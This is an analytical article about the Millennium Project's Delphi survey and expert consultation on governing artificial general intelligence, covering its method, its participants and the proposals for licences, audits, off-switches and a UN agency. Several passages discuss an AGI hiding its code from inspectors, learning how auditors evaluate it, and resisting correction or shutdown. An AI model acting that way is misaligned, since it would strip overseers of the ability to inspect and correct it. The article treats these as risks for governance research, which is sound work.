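# The Millennium Project's Real-Time Delphi on governing artificial general intelligence

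## The Millennium Project, its definitions of AI, and the Delphi method

The Millennium Project's Real-Time Delphi on artificial general intelligence (AGI) was an online survey about the rules and institutions that should govern an AI able to solve new problems as well as people can. The Millennium Project, a futures research organisation based in Washington, first collected the views of 55 experts and public figures on 22 questions and published them in August 2023. It used this material to write the survey questionnaire, which was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. The project's report on the survey, *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), concluded that most participants wanted AGI governed both nationally and globally, with businesses, universities and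 civil society taking part alongside governments. The rule with the most support, given a 9 or a 10 by 70% of raters, was that both humans and automatic controls should be able to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules. Participants agreed less about institutions, with 51% rating the most popular of five models for global governance high or very high in effectiveness.

### The Project and its Nodes

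The Millennium Project is an independent non-profit think tank that started in 1996, after a three-year feasibility study funded by the United Nations University, UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its staff publish the *State of the Future* reports and a handbook of 37 methods for thinking about the future, and track 15 global challenges, from clean water to the ethics of science. The Millennium Project (2026) said in a press release that more than 4,500 experts had taken part in its research since its founding.

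Most of those people come to the Project through its 72 Nodes. A Node is a local group of people and institutions that represents the Project in a country or region, or takes charge of a subject. Under the Project's *Memorandum of Understanding*, each Node organises itself and selects its own chair. When the coordinating office plans an international study, the Node picks a regional panel of people with extensive knowledge and, ideally, fresh ideas; the memorandum gives three people per field as an example. If the budget allows, the Node also translates the questionnaire, collects the replies and sends them back in English before the deadline.

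This arrangement brought the 2023 survey answers from Quito, Sofia and Chengdu. Node chairs and other contacts of the Project chose whom to invite, and they turned to people they knew or knew of, so the respondents were not a random sample. The percentages in the results therefore describe the views of the people who answered and can't be generalized to AI researchers, diplomats or any country.

Jerome Glenn, the Project's chief executive, led the study. The team of nine also included Theodore Gordon, a co-founder of the Project and an early user of the Delphi method, and Elizabeth Florescu, its director of research. Four other members chaired or co-chaired Nodes in Bulgaria, China, the United Kingdom and Venezuela. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the first phase. Glenn later chaired a panel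 on AGI for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly.

### Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

Glenn had sorted AI into three kinds in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper for the European Commission that preceded the study. The paper defines artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) as software with a single purpose. AGI can reason about novel problems roughly as humans do, and humans set its goals. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) sets its own goals, without human awareness or understanding. Glenn did not make human-level performance the test of AGI, because narrow programs had already passed that level in chess, protein folding and other fields. Glenn put ChatGPT, new at the time, in a "gray area" between narrow and general AI, together with DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could perform 604 tasks.

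The study kept the three kinds of AI but defined AGI more precisely. *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), the Millennium Project's report on the 55 experts, defines an AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel and complex problems, with strategies as good as a human's or better. It defines ASI as an AGI that has become independent of people, develops its own purposes and keeps extending its intelligence beyond that of humanity as a whole. In its later report on the survey, the Millennium Project added that an AGI given an objective could, for example, query data sources, telephone people and rewrite its own code to gain an ability it lacked.

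By these definitions, AGI differs from ANI in being general, autonomous and able to modify itself, while ASI differs from AGI in who controls it, including who sets its goals. Glenn (2026), in *Work must begin today on forging international agreements*, compares the three to a young child, a teenager and an adult. Parents control the child, have some control over the teenager and have none over the adult. The argument for the whole study rests on the same reasoning. If nobody can govern an ASI once it exists, the rules have to take effect at the AGI stage, which is the study's subject.

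The definitions also limited what the survey covered. By then the Project had dropped the grey area and counted the generative AI of 2023 as narrow, in the same class as software that diagnoses cancer or drives a car. The survey therefore excluded ChatGPT, which was a year old when the questionnaire opened. It also excluded military systems, at least from the 41 proposed requirements, which the organisers presented to participants as rules for "nonmilitary" AGI.

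The Project drew the line there because, in its view, no existing rules covered AGI. *AGI Background* (2024), a Millennium Project briefing sheet, describes generative AI as a tool and AGI as something more like an agent, and lists the instruments that the Project thought covered only the tool: the European Union's AI Act, China's AI legislation, a UN General Assembly resolution and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments had signed. The conclusion that AGI had no rules depends heavily on the Project's definitions. The EU's Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable, and a reader who does not accept the three-way division could fairly call those duties a first attempt at governing AGI. Participants were divided on how much the line mattered, with 49% of raters giving a 9 or a 10 to the requirement that governance distinguish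 clearly between AGI and ANI.

This also meant that everyone who answered was judging rules for a machine nobody had built. They had no evidence of how audits or off-switches worked on a real AGI. Each participant had to imagine the system, and they imagined very different things. One, in a written comment, put the chance of a technological singularity within six years at 90% and expected machines whose goals humans could neither know nor influence. Another thought no global model would be workable until AGI was a mature technology with well-understood ways of failing. Both may have rated the same requirement while imagining quite different systems.

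By late 2026 the boundary between ANI and AGI had become much harder to place. Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides for a May briefing of the former Assembly presidents, divides AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and Glenn noted that by this definition "some say we have achieved AGI". Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself recursively, which Glenn thought possible in two to five years. Later AGI is in transition to ASI. The study's 2023 definition, which included self-edited code, matches the middle stage, so the term now also covers systems that the survey did not ask about. In September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same after the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's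 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It also records that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 99.9% when the test software preserved the model's reasoning between moves. AI has also come some way towards the middle stage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide what to scale or deploy. Today's systems therefore meet much of the 2023 definition, in generality and in autonomous work on new problems, but they improve their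 successors under human direction and do not yet rewrite themselves at will.

### The Delphi method

Delphi is a way of getting a joint judgement from experts without putting them in a room together. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed it in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. They distrusted committees, where a senior or talkative member can sway the others and people find it awkward to abandon a position they have defended aloud. For their first experiment they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Each expert answered five questionnaires alone. Between questionnaires, the organisers passed on facts and considerations that had come up, without saying who had raised them. The estimates differed by a factor of a hundred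 at first, but only by a factor of about two by the end.

The procedure that grew out of this work usually asks for a number, such as a year or a quantity. In the first round, participants answer separately. The organisers work out the median and the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and send these back with an anonymous summary of the reasons. In the second round, participants may change their answers, and those who remain far from the middle explain why. The organisers share these explanations with everyone in the third round. When the answers have mostly stopped changing, usually after three or four rounds, the organisers report the final median as the group's judgement and the remaining spread as a measure of disagreement.

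Anonymity lets participants change their answers without embarrassment, and controlled feedback spreads information that only one or two people had. However, anonymous participants do not have to defend careless answers, and the organisers decide which reasons to pass on and how to word them. Agreement at the end is also hard to interpret. Participants may have changed their answers because an argument persuaded them, or simply because they saw where the median was. The final spread of answers looks the same in either case, and only the written reasons can help to tell which happened.

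Gordon links this history to the 2023 study. In 1964, Gordon and Helmer ran a large RAND survey on the future of science, automation, population, space travel and war, which made the Delphi method widely known. In 1968 both helped found the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in the United States. The Millennium Project used Delphi only for the second phase of its AGI study. In the first phase, it printed most of the 55 experts' names beside their views and did not ask them to reconsider. The second-phase survey included Delphi's usual feedback and chance to revise answers, but it replaced the rounds with a single questionnaire that participants could reopen as often as they liked until the deadline.

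### Forecasts and policy options

RAND's early Delphi studies mostly concerned facts and dates. An estimate such as the year of the first Moon landing can eventually be checked, so researchers can compare a panel's error with that of an ordinary committee or a plain average. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed such experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate. The main evidence that the method works therefore comes from questions whose answers can be checked.

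Murray Turoff, an American information scientist, proposed a different use of the method around 1970, the policy Delphi, in which participants consider what somebody ought to do. They rate each option, typically for desirability and feasibility, and argue about it in writing. Turoff wanted to give a decision-maker every serious option with the best case for and against it, not to have the group settle the matter. Unlike a forecaster, who would have considered the work unfinished if participants still disagreed, he counted lasting disagreement as a finding.

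The Millennium Project's survey belongs to this second kind. Its first six questions were about what a system of AGI governance should include. The next five were about how effective a particular global model would be. Answers to these resemble forecasts, but they are conditional on governments building the institution, and the questions specified no result by which its success could later be measured. In the twelfth, participants could describe a model of their own. None of the questions was about when AGI would arrive. The Millennium Project states in its report that many experts thought AGI possible in three to five years, but this is background from the organisers, not a survey finding.

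No later event can therefore prove the ratings right or wrong. If an AGI appears in 2027 and a built-in off-switch stops it, that will not prove that the 70% who gave that rule a 9 or a 10 were right. The accuracy that Rowe and Wright found in forecasting panels does not support the figure either. Readers can check whether the list of options was complete, who rated them, and how well the report conveys the objections. The survey report falls short of Turoff's standard in conveying objections. For each requirement it gives only the share of raters who chose 9 or 10, so a rule that everyone else thought tolerable looks the same as one that everyone else rejected. The disagreement appears mainly in the written comments, where one participant calls the UN the only feasible place for global governance of AI and another, who trusts private competition more than public regulation, asks who regulates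 the regulators.

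## How the 22 questions were written and put to 55 experts

Much of what survey participants later rated came from Phase 1, which the Millennium Project began in December 2022 and reported on in August 2023. The Project reviewed professional articles, conference proceedings and online sources. A steering committee then wrote 22 questions about the path from ANI to AGI and listed 55 people, whom it called "AGI experts and thought leaders". The Phase 1 report lists short statements under each question, with the speakers' names and employers. It has no tally of who agreed with whom.

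The study started with little money. The Millennium Project's *First steps for Artificial General Intelligence governance study have begun* (2022) mentions an "unsolicited small grant" from the Future of Life Institute and a contract for Glenn to write a paper on AGI for the European Commission, through the Austrian Institute of Technology. The Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation, a Dubai government body, paid for Phase 1. When the report came out, the Project was still looking for money for the survey and the scenarios.

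### The questions and their origin

The questions fall into four groups. Three are about the origin or self-emergence of AGI: how today's AI might develop into AGI, what could go wrong if that development is ungoverned or badly governed, and what initial conditions or guardrails would keep a harmful ASI from emerging later. Another three are about value alignment, morality and values: what values AGI needs beyond those already agreed for narrow AI, how to prioritize them, and how to align AGI's goals with human ones.

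Eight questions cover governance and regulations, including how to manage international cooperation while countries and companies race for leadership, whether AGIs should have rights, and how treaties can stop power from becoming more centralised. The seven questions on control include how to keep AGI away from organised crime and terrorists, what could disrupt enforcement, and how quantum computing will affect control. In question 22, the experts could raise any other issue that needs attention for AGI to turn out well.

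In the Commission paper, published in February 2023, Glenn listed 13 questions about future AGI. Nine of them are also among the study's 22, most almost word for word. Glenn wrote the paper alongside the study, so the committee may have supplied some of the paper's questions as well as borrowing from it. Two of the 13 have no counterpart in the study. One was how officials of bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would design their agencies if they were starting today. The other was how far leading AGI figures and the main interested parties agree on how governance issues are framed, which would have let the 55 experts dispute the other questions.

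The paper also explains why the study dealt mostly with how to govern AGI and very little with whether to. Because rules would come too late for ASI, Glenn wanted a governance system that could keep pace with a machine that changes itself, apply worldwide, and exist before the first AGI. Glenn conceded that each requirement seemed unfeasible and all three together seemed impossible, but thought the attempt necessary because the alternative was leaving the outcome to chance.

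### Glenn's seven models of governance

The paper lists seven possible models for governing AGI, each with a short verdict. The Phase 1 report reprints them in an appendix with small wording changes.

| Model | Glenn's verdict |
|---|---|
| An agency like the IAEA or the World Trade Organization (WTO), with enforcement powers | Easiest to understand, but likely to be too static for AGI |
| A body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, working alongside treaties | This approach has not led to a governance system for climate change |
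| An online collective intelligence system that governs through information, such as the audit and licensing status of each AGI | Useful for choosing an AGI system, but no proof that information alone could govern how AGI evolves |
| Global Governance Coordinating Committees, which rely on national sanctions, court rulings in different countries and insurance premiums | Flexible, but developers would have too many ways to avoid the standards |
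| Standards from the UN or the engineering bodies ISO and IEEE, as a basis for audits and licences | Would affect what people buy, but every country would have to ratify an agreement |
| Separate parts of AGI governance under existing bodies, such as the WTO and the UN agencies for telecommunications and intellectual property | Likely to happen to some extent, but not enough to cover every AGI |
| A decentralised, semi-autonomous TransInstitution | Could be the most effective, but the hardest to establish, because its components are new concepts |

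TransInstitution is the Millennium Project's term for a body that governments, businesses, universities, civil society and international organisations run jointly. Glenn doubted that the other six models would work well enough, but his only criticism of this one was that it would be hard to set up. The experts who replied probably saw these verdicts. The appendix seems to reproduce the sheet they received, since it includes a note that readers can add a web link to their short answers. If so, they read Glenn's preference before they answered question 8, on the options for governing AGI. None of the models came with a fuller case from somebody who favoured it.

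The list of models changed after Phase 1. In slides for a planning meeting at the Dubai Future Foundation in November, the Millennium Project (2023) kept the IAEA-like agency and the information system, and combined the TransInstitution with a set of narrow AIs for particular functions. It replaced the other four models with a UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI, an AGI that nobody owns, and a plan to put the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision. The chip plan came from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is the only model on either list that the Project attributed to one of the 55 experts.

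### The people on the list

The 55 experts include the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also a podcaster, a science fiction author and a doctoral student. Two worked for UN bodies. Six are anonymous: three at Chinese organisations, two at Russian ones, and a retired specialist in AGI risk from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Project did not publish its criteria for choosing the 55. Nobody on the list has a stated affiliation in Africa, Latin America or India.

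In September 2023, Sirkka Heinonen and Paula Pättikangas of the Finland Futures Research Centre presented the Millennium Project's report to a discussion group and recorded its comments. Participants remarked that the interviewees were overwhelmingly men and mostly from the United States or China. They wondered whether people from the Global South or the Nordic welfare states would have had different views, and suggested analyzing the responses by respondents' backgrounds.

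Some of the 55 experts had ties to the Future of Life Institute, a funder of the study. The list of experts gives the institute as an affiliation for Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who worked on Skype. Tallinn helped set up the institute in 2014, according to the episode notes of London Futurists, a podcast that David Wood of the study team co-hosts. The notes also mention that Elon Musk was involved with the institute and its open letter, which asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Tegmark and Tallinn both argue for that pause in the Phase 1 report. These ties don't show that the institute influenced the study, and the Project also printed Bill Gates's argument against a pause and one respondent's rejection of all AI regulation.

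The study team had other ties to the experts. Paul Werbos, a retired programme director at the US National Science Foundation, was one of the team's nine members and also one of the 55 experts, with entries under five questions. Another member, Amara Angelica, was an editor at SingularityNET, a company that runs a decentralised network of AI programs, and Wood is an adviser there. SingularityNET's chief executive, Ben Goertzel, has entries under 21 of the 22 questions, more than anyone else, so his case for decentralised AI appears in the report far more often than any other position.

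### Replies and public statements

The Project interviewed some experts, received written answers from others, and took the views of the rest from statements they had made online. The Phase 1 report gives no numbers for these groups, but according to the November slides, the Project had interviewed about 25 people and "documented another 30". The next slide nevertheless lists all 55 under the heading "Given 22 Questions". If the earlier slide is right, more than half of the people listed never answered the questionnaire. The 30 may have received the questions and not replied, or the Project may never have approached them.

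The report labels the source of only a few entries, but others contain clues.

| Person | Questions with an entry | Evidence of where the words came from |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2 | The list of experts says "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog" |
| Max Tegmark | 1 | The label names a programme, DV Business Special |
| Eric Horvitz, Microsoft | 1 | The label refers to a scientific paper that Horvitz co-wrote |
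| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 3 | One entry is from Twitter, and another is a rejoinder to Yann LeCun of Meta |
| Elon Musk | 3 | Links lead to two points in a video |
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | 2 | A link leads to a video |
| Bill Gates | 1 | None |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | 9 | One entry refers the reader to question 6, so Russell was probably working from the numbered list |
| Ben Goertzel | 21 | Asked where the best work on AGI governance was being done, Goertzel answered "This interview!" |

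Gates's words are probably a public remark too. They appear under question 2, about the results of bad governance, but they deal with the proposed pause, which the question does not mention. Similarly, Musk's entry under question 16, about organised crime and terrorism, deals with the need for a regulator to stop companies from cutting corners. The Project evidently filed these statements under the nearest heading. They are real opinions, but readers can't treat them as answers to the questions or infer anything from what Altman, Gates or Musk left out. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, is on the list of 55 but has no statement in the report.

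*Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), The Millennium Project's press release for the report, describes the contents more precisely as "interviews and collected insights". It then names Altman, Gates and Musk as examples of the experts included, which gives most prominence to people who probably did not answer any of the questions.

The number of entries also varies a good deal between questions. Question 1, on the path to AGI, has 31 entries and question 2 has 29, while question 15, on enforcement powers, has seven and question 17, on audits, has five. Public figures often talk about the future of AI but rarely about how to audit it, so collected statements could provide answers to the opening questions but not the later ones. Only a handful of the "55 experts" gave views on the matters that became the core of the survey.

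ChatGPT is not among the 55 experts, but its answers to questions 19 and 21 appear in the same format as theirs. Question 19 was how a governance model could correct bad actions that an AGI's designers had not foreseen. ChatGPT's answer was a "pause command" that traces how, when and by whom a decision was made, followed by a patch worked out with a human, with a warning that patches could accumulate and cause anomalies of their own. Glenn's paper contains the same idea and warning in much the same wording. Whoever put the question to ChatGPT had almost certainly given it Glenn's text, so its answer adds no independent opinion. Even so, Heinonen and Pättikangas's slides summarising the interviewees' views include two proposals that match sentences in the answer: an ability to pause and evaluate an AGI that does something unexpected, and criteria for when an AGI should check with humans.

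### What the questions took for granted

Question 17 assumes that audits of an AGI "would have to be continuous" and asks only how to deal with the values behind them. This assumption comes from Glenn's paper. An AGI that keeps rewriting its code may no longer be the program that an inspector approved last month, so an annual audit like a company's would not be enough. Glenn also assumed that an AGI would need a licence and that a licence would require an audit, and concluded that audit software would have to be attached to the AGI and evolve with it. The argument is reasonable if AGI edits itself, as the study's definition requires. For a system that changes only when its developer releases a new version, inspecting each version might be enough.

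In the paper, Glenn wondered whether anybody could inspect an AGI that did not want inspection and hid its new code, whether an algorithm could be kept from learning how auditors evaluate it, and whether off-switches were possible in AGI. None of these doubts became one of the 22 questions. Experts could raise them under question 17, but that question was about the values an audit should apply and presupposed the audit itself.

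Question 15 exists in three versions. In the body of the Phase 1 report, it concerns the enforcement powers needed "to make a UN Convention on AGI effective". The report's appendix and the project's web page, The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023), instead have "an international AGI treaty", and the November slides have "the UN Agency". These are different proposals, because a treaty can exist without the UN and a convention doesn't require a new agency. It is unclear which version each expert saw. Yudong Yang of the Chinese company Alibaba explained how a regulator could set and enforce audit standards, without mentioning a treaty or the UN. That answer fits one of the 13 questions in Glenn's paper much better, so Yang may have answered an earlier draft.

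All three versions are about what powers the institution needs, not whether it should exist. Several other questions take the same approach, including question 12, on experiments that could inform the text of an international agreement. This is a sensible way to collect design ideas, because people debating whether to have a treaty seldom get as far as its enforcement clauses, but it is a poor measure of how many experts want a treaty.

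The committee left room for objections. Question 9 asks what risks arise from attempts to govern AGI, and adds, "Might some measures be counterproductive?" Only six people have entries under it. Question 6 allows that alignment may be impossible. Question 22 is open to anything, and Goertzel used it to argue that regulation mattered less than who owned the AGIs. Respondents also rejected the premises of other questions outright, and the Project printed what they wrote. But no question covered the choice between national rules and a UN treaty.

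Wood began differently in a public survey, Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, which drew on the study's interim findings and was meant to feed back into it. The survey first asks participants whether they accept its definition of AGI, and it includes "AGI will never exist" among the answers on timing, so Wood could count the people who doubted the whole subject.

The difference matters for the Project's conclusions. In the August press release, Glenn called for a UN convention and a UN agency for AGI. The agency had already appeared in one of the Commission paper's scenarios. The press release also presents it as a finding that no existing governance model is ready for AGI. Some of the experts believed this, but the Project did not ask all of them about it, and Glenn had already expressed much the same view in the paper.

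## What the 55 experts said about licensing, audits and the UN

In their answers in the Phase 1 report, the experts discussed certification, audits, inspections and treaties, but none mentioned licences. National licensing, a rule that nobody may develop or use an AGI without a government's permission, appears only in the report's appendix, among Glenn's models of governance. It later became central to the survey.

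Two of the experts, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, called for licensing when they gave evidence to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, a month before the report came out. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, called the licensing of AI providers a prerequisite for effective regulation, together with a register of hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He did not think this had to be onerous, because an American restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit and about 50,000 new restaurants still open every year. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, asked for licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems. The Phase 1 report includes neither proposal, so its lack of answers about licensing does not show that the experts opposed it.

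### Certification and continuous audits

Question 17, on the values that continuous audits of an AGI would apply, drew five answers. Irakli Beridze of the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute thought that a new international organisation should certify the audit system, and that member states would have to trust it. Under a later question, Beridze said the organisation should also certify the auditing firms and their software. An anonymous respondent at the Russian Academy of Sciences thought auditors could use existing tests of machine-learning models for bias, inaccuracy and shifts in a model's data or outputs, and suggested independent certification centres around the world. Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET called continuous auditing a technical problem that was not especially hard. Goertzel's company TrueAGI was working on it, so Goertzel had both relevant experience and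 a commercial interest. David Kelley of AGI Lab wanted AGI systems to be free to develop their own values.

The fifth answer came from Francesca Rossi, IBM's head of AI ethics, who wanted auditors to examine how people use an AI system and leave research and development alone. Rossi argued that restrictions on research could prevent discoveries that would make AI safer, including better ways to align it with human values. Bengio's answer to question 8 instead calls for independent audits and for limits or bans on both developing and deploying systems with unacceptable risks. Gabriel Mukobi, a doctoral student at Stanford, favored starting early because a powerful system should first run in a simulation with no internet connection and go into real use last. Rossi's approach suits an AI that does harm only through the purposes people choose for it, but would come too late for one that could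 act on its own during testing. The former OECD expert's answer to Rossi's worry about research was to spend much more on safety work while taking care that it did not also speed up the development of more capable AI.

None of the five named a value an auditor should check for, although that was the question. Only Goertzel directly addressed a system that keeps changing. The Russian respondent's tests are a sensible start, but they measure a model's data and outputs, not the changes an AGI makes to its own code.

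Question 19 was about how to correct unforeseen harmful actions by an AGI. Yudong Yang of Alibaba and Shaoqun Chen, the head of a Chinese internet company, both described a feedback loop in which people monitor what the AGI does, compare it with what they intended, and revise its utility function, the formula for what the system tries to maximise. Juan Del Ser of Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre, suggested that an institution also check the owner's repairs, possibly on an isolated copy of the AGI.

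Two of the AGI developers rejected the premise. Kelley called the question nonsensical because AGI Lab's systems had no utility function and could change their goals. Goertzel thought that an AGI built to maximise a fixed formula would probably kill everyone, so he wanted AGI built differently. Russell had argued similarly under question 6 that an AI that remains uncertain about what people want will ask before doing anything risky and will let them switch it off. If Russell is right, the feedback loop could work, because the system would accept correction. Yang and Chen did not explain how the loop would work on a system that resisted.

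### The case for a UN treaty and agency

Beridze gave the fullest account of how an international regime might come about. One or more countries would start negotiations at the UN, and all the major AGI countries would take part, along with the companies. The treaty would set up an organisation able to certify and audit AGI, and a verification method that every party trusted. It would also reward beneficial projects, so that the gains did not go only to a few countries. Beridze cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for including companies, since its negotiators had brought in the chemical industry.

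Beridze recommended studying verification under that convention, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, but warned that all three had major drawbacks as models for AI. The states that concluded the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, for example, did not include a verification system.

Beridze also believed that nobody was yet talking about a UN convention or agency for AGI, which was out of date by the time the report appeared. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in spring 2023, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea soon afterwards. All three founders are among the 55 experts, but the Project printed nothing from them about their proposal.

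The Project treated Bengio's views in much the same way. *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, a blog post by Bengio, contains the answer to question 8 almost word for word. In the longer written testimony, Bengio goes further and calls a treaty and a UN agency "akin to the IAEA" necessary. Under Bengio's plan, domestic regulators would enforce minimum global standards, and trade barriers would put pressure on countries that did not comply. The Phase 1 report mentions only Bengio's wish for new international institutions. The answer to question 7 is also misleading, apparently because the Project joined two separate statements. In it, Bengio's hopes for global coordination are followed by a sentence that places "this work" in secure laboratories under multinational oversight. In Bengio's original, that sentence is about developing defences against rogue AI.

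Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, feared that 193 governments, few with much AI expertise, would each write their own rules and require companies to train separate models. He wanted a well-funded global body, modelled on the IAEA, to set standards and build tools against cybercrime and disinformation. *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, which Marcus wrote with Reuel for *The Economist*, had made the same case. According to The Decoder, it proposed a neutral non-profit supported by governments, business and society, with the IAEA and its inspection rights as one possible model.

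Marcus, Yang and Russell all cited the IAEA as a model, but they had different institutions in mind. Marcus's would do research and set standards. Yang wanted the UN General Assembly to authorise a body to deal with the use of AGI as a weapon. Russell called something like the IAEA "a start", and thought governments would eventually have to regulate computer hardware so that it would not run any code not certified as safe.

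### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

The IAEA sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Lambert Hogenhout, who worked on data and technology at the UN Secretariat, thought a similar agency for AI could do some good but would be much harder to set up, for three reasons.

1. Atomic bombs already existed when governments created the IAEA, and several countries had them, whereas nobody knows what AI will be able to do in five or ten years. Nuclear technology also needs rare materials and special equipment. AI research is openly available and many people have the hardware, so somebody could build a dangerous system more or less unnoticed.
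2. Nuclear energy and nuclear bombs are clearly distinct. AI has many uses with grey areas between them, which makes it harder for countries to agree on what is acceptable.
3. Military use is not the only risk from AI, or even the main one. The real risks of AGI are still unclear, so the agency would have to solve a problem that nobody had yet defined.

The comparison is weakest on detection, because inspectors need something to find. Russell's certified hardware would address this by letting them check chips instead of hidden software. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, similarly wanted a limit on the number of computing operations used to train an AI, which auditors could measure. Whether either would work depends on how much computing power AGI needs, as the former OECD expert explained under question 1. If AGI requires a large increase in scale, regulators need to deal only with a few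 big AI companies, cloud providers and chip makers. If better algorithms are enough, they have to police a very large number of people. Goertzel expected that developers would need fewer and fewer computers to reach a given level of intelligence, but none of the three gave figures.

Russell acknowledged a second weakness of the proposal in the Senate testimony. Nobody yet knows how to write a safety criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten human existence. Without one, the hardware would have nothing reliable to check. As a fallback, Russell suggested under question 3 allowing only forms of AI that people can prove safe, such as systems limited to yes-or-no answers. This restriction would rule out much of what makes AGI attractive to its developers.

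Others found different faults with the comparison. An anonymous member of a Chinese information technology association noted that governments control most nuclear technology while companies such as Microsoft and Google control AI, and concluded that the companies should have the same rights as governments in any agreement. A milder solution would be to follow Beridze's chemical weapons precedent, in which industry joins the negotiations but does not get an equal vote. Beridze also thought AGI, unlike the technology the IAEA deals with, would change constantly and might need a new kind of organisation.

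The former OECD expert thought even a faithful copy of the IAEA would not be good enough. Nuclear plants, airlines and high-security biology laboratories have all had accidents, and the world has survived occasional treaty breaches, but the expert argued that a single uncontrollable superintelligence could cause human extinction. This argument depends on the first failure being fatal, and not every expert feared AI for that reason. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought the biggest danger was incompetent AI making important decisions badly. Ordinary regulators can learn from mistakes of that kind.

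The same debate went on outside the study. CIRSD, an international relations think tank, names Marcus and Altman among those who wanted an IAEA for AI, and nuclear specialists such as Ian J. Stewart among those who argued against the comparison. The Carnegie Endowment expected a collection of institutions with different tasks rather than a single agency.

### The arms race

The Russian Academy respondent, answering questions 7 and 21, said countries could not cooperate in the middle of a race. This respondent thought that countries form coalitions only to counter other countries, and that the United States and China would do anything to gain and keep the lead. Goertzel reached the same conclusion, arguing that AGI promises so much wealth and power that governments would sign a treaty and then disobey it. According to The Millennium Project's summary, some participants in the later survey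 similarly objected that the UN had not stopped nuclear proliferation or the use of land mines, and questioned why it would succeed with AGI.

Bengio replied that rival powers had signed nuclear treaties during the Cold War because each stood to lose more by staying out. He expected China to take part, since authoritarian and democratic governments both fear losing control and China had been the fastest to regulate AI. A respondent at Russia's Higher School of Economics also pointed to successful cooperation in space, nuclear security and health care. These precedents show that rivals can cooperate, but they don't resolve Goertzel's point about cheating, because the nuclear powers could count many of each other's missiles and Hogenhout thought AI was far easier to hide.

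Russell argued that nobody benefits from winning the race unless AGI is safe everywhere. If governments believed this, they would have much less reason to cheat, because the winner would lose control along with everyone else. But a government that expects to control its own AGI will still want to be first. The former OECD expert recognised this problem, citing uncertainty about the risk, mistrust, and the enormous rewards for the first country to build a controllable superintelligence. The expert's first recommendation was therefore a body of evidence on AI risk that all sides trusted, giving the best available estimates even if these were uncertain.

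David Shapiro, an alignment consultant, and the novelist Karl Schroeder assumed there would be a race and wanted to steer it. Shapiro wanted a desirable Nash equilibrium, in which safe development is in each country's interest and no country can do better by changing its strategy alone. Shapiro proposed that governments and universities publish tested methods for aligning autonomous AI for everyone to adopt. This would make safe development easier, but Shapiro did not show that it would benefit a country more than racing. Geoffrey Hinton, whose main concern here was autonomous weapons, wanted something like a Geneva Convention. Hinton thought public protest might persuade the American government but doubted it would sway Vladimir Putin.

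The former OECD expert offered a plan that did not need worldwide trust at the start. Effective control would begin in the United States, then extend to China, then to other countries as they developed advanced AI, and finally to every country. National laws and agreements between a few governments might be enough in the short term. The United States and China could agree out of self-interest, because neither wants advanced AI to spread to many more countries. Other countries would receive a share of the benefits in return for restraint.

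Of the printed answers, this one best answers the Russian respondent, because it needs only a common interest between two rivals. The same respondent's other objection, under question 9, also applies to it, namely that a global system could quietly protect the leading country and raise barriers for its competitors. The plan would give the first two countries that advantage, and the promise to share benefits would have to make up for it. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* describes a related approach, in which key countries regulate AI at home and influence the rest through measures such as export controls on chips. That approach does not prioritize a treaty, whereas the former OECD expert thought a universal agreement would eventually be necessary.

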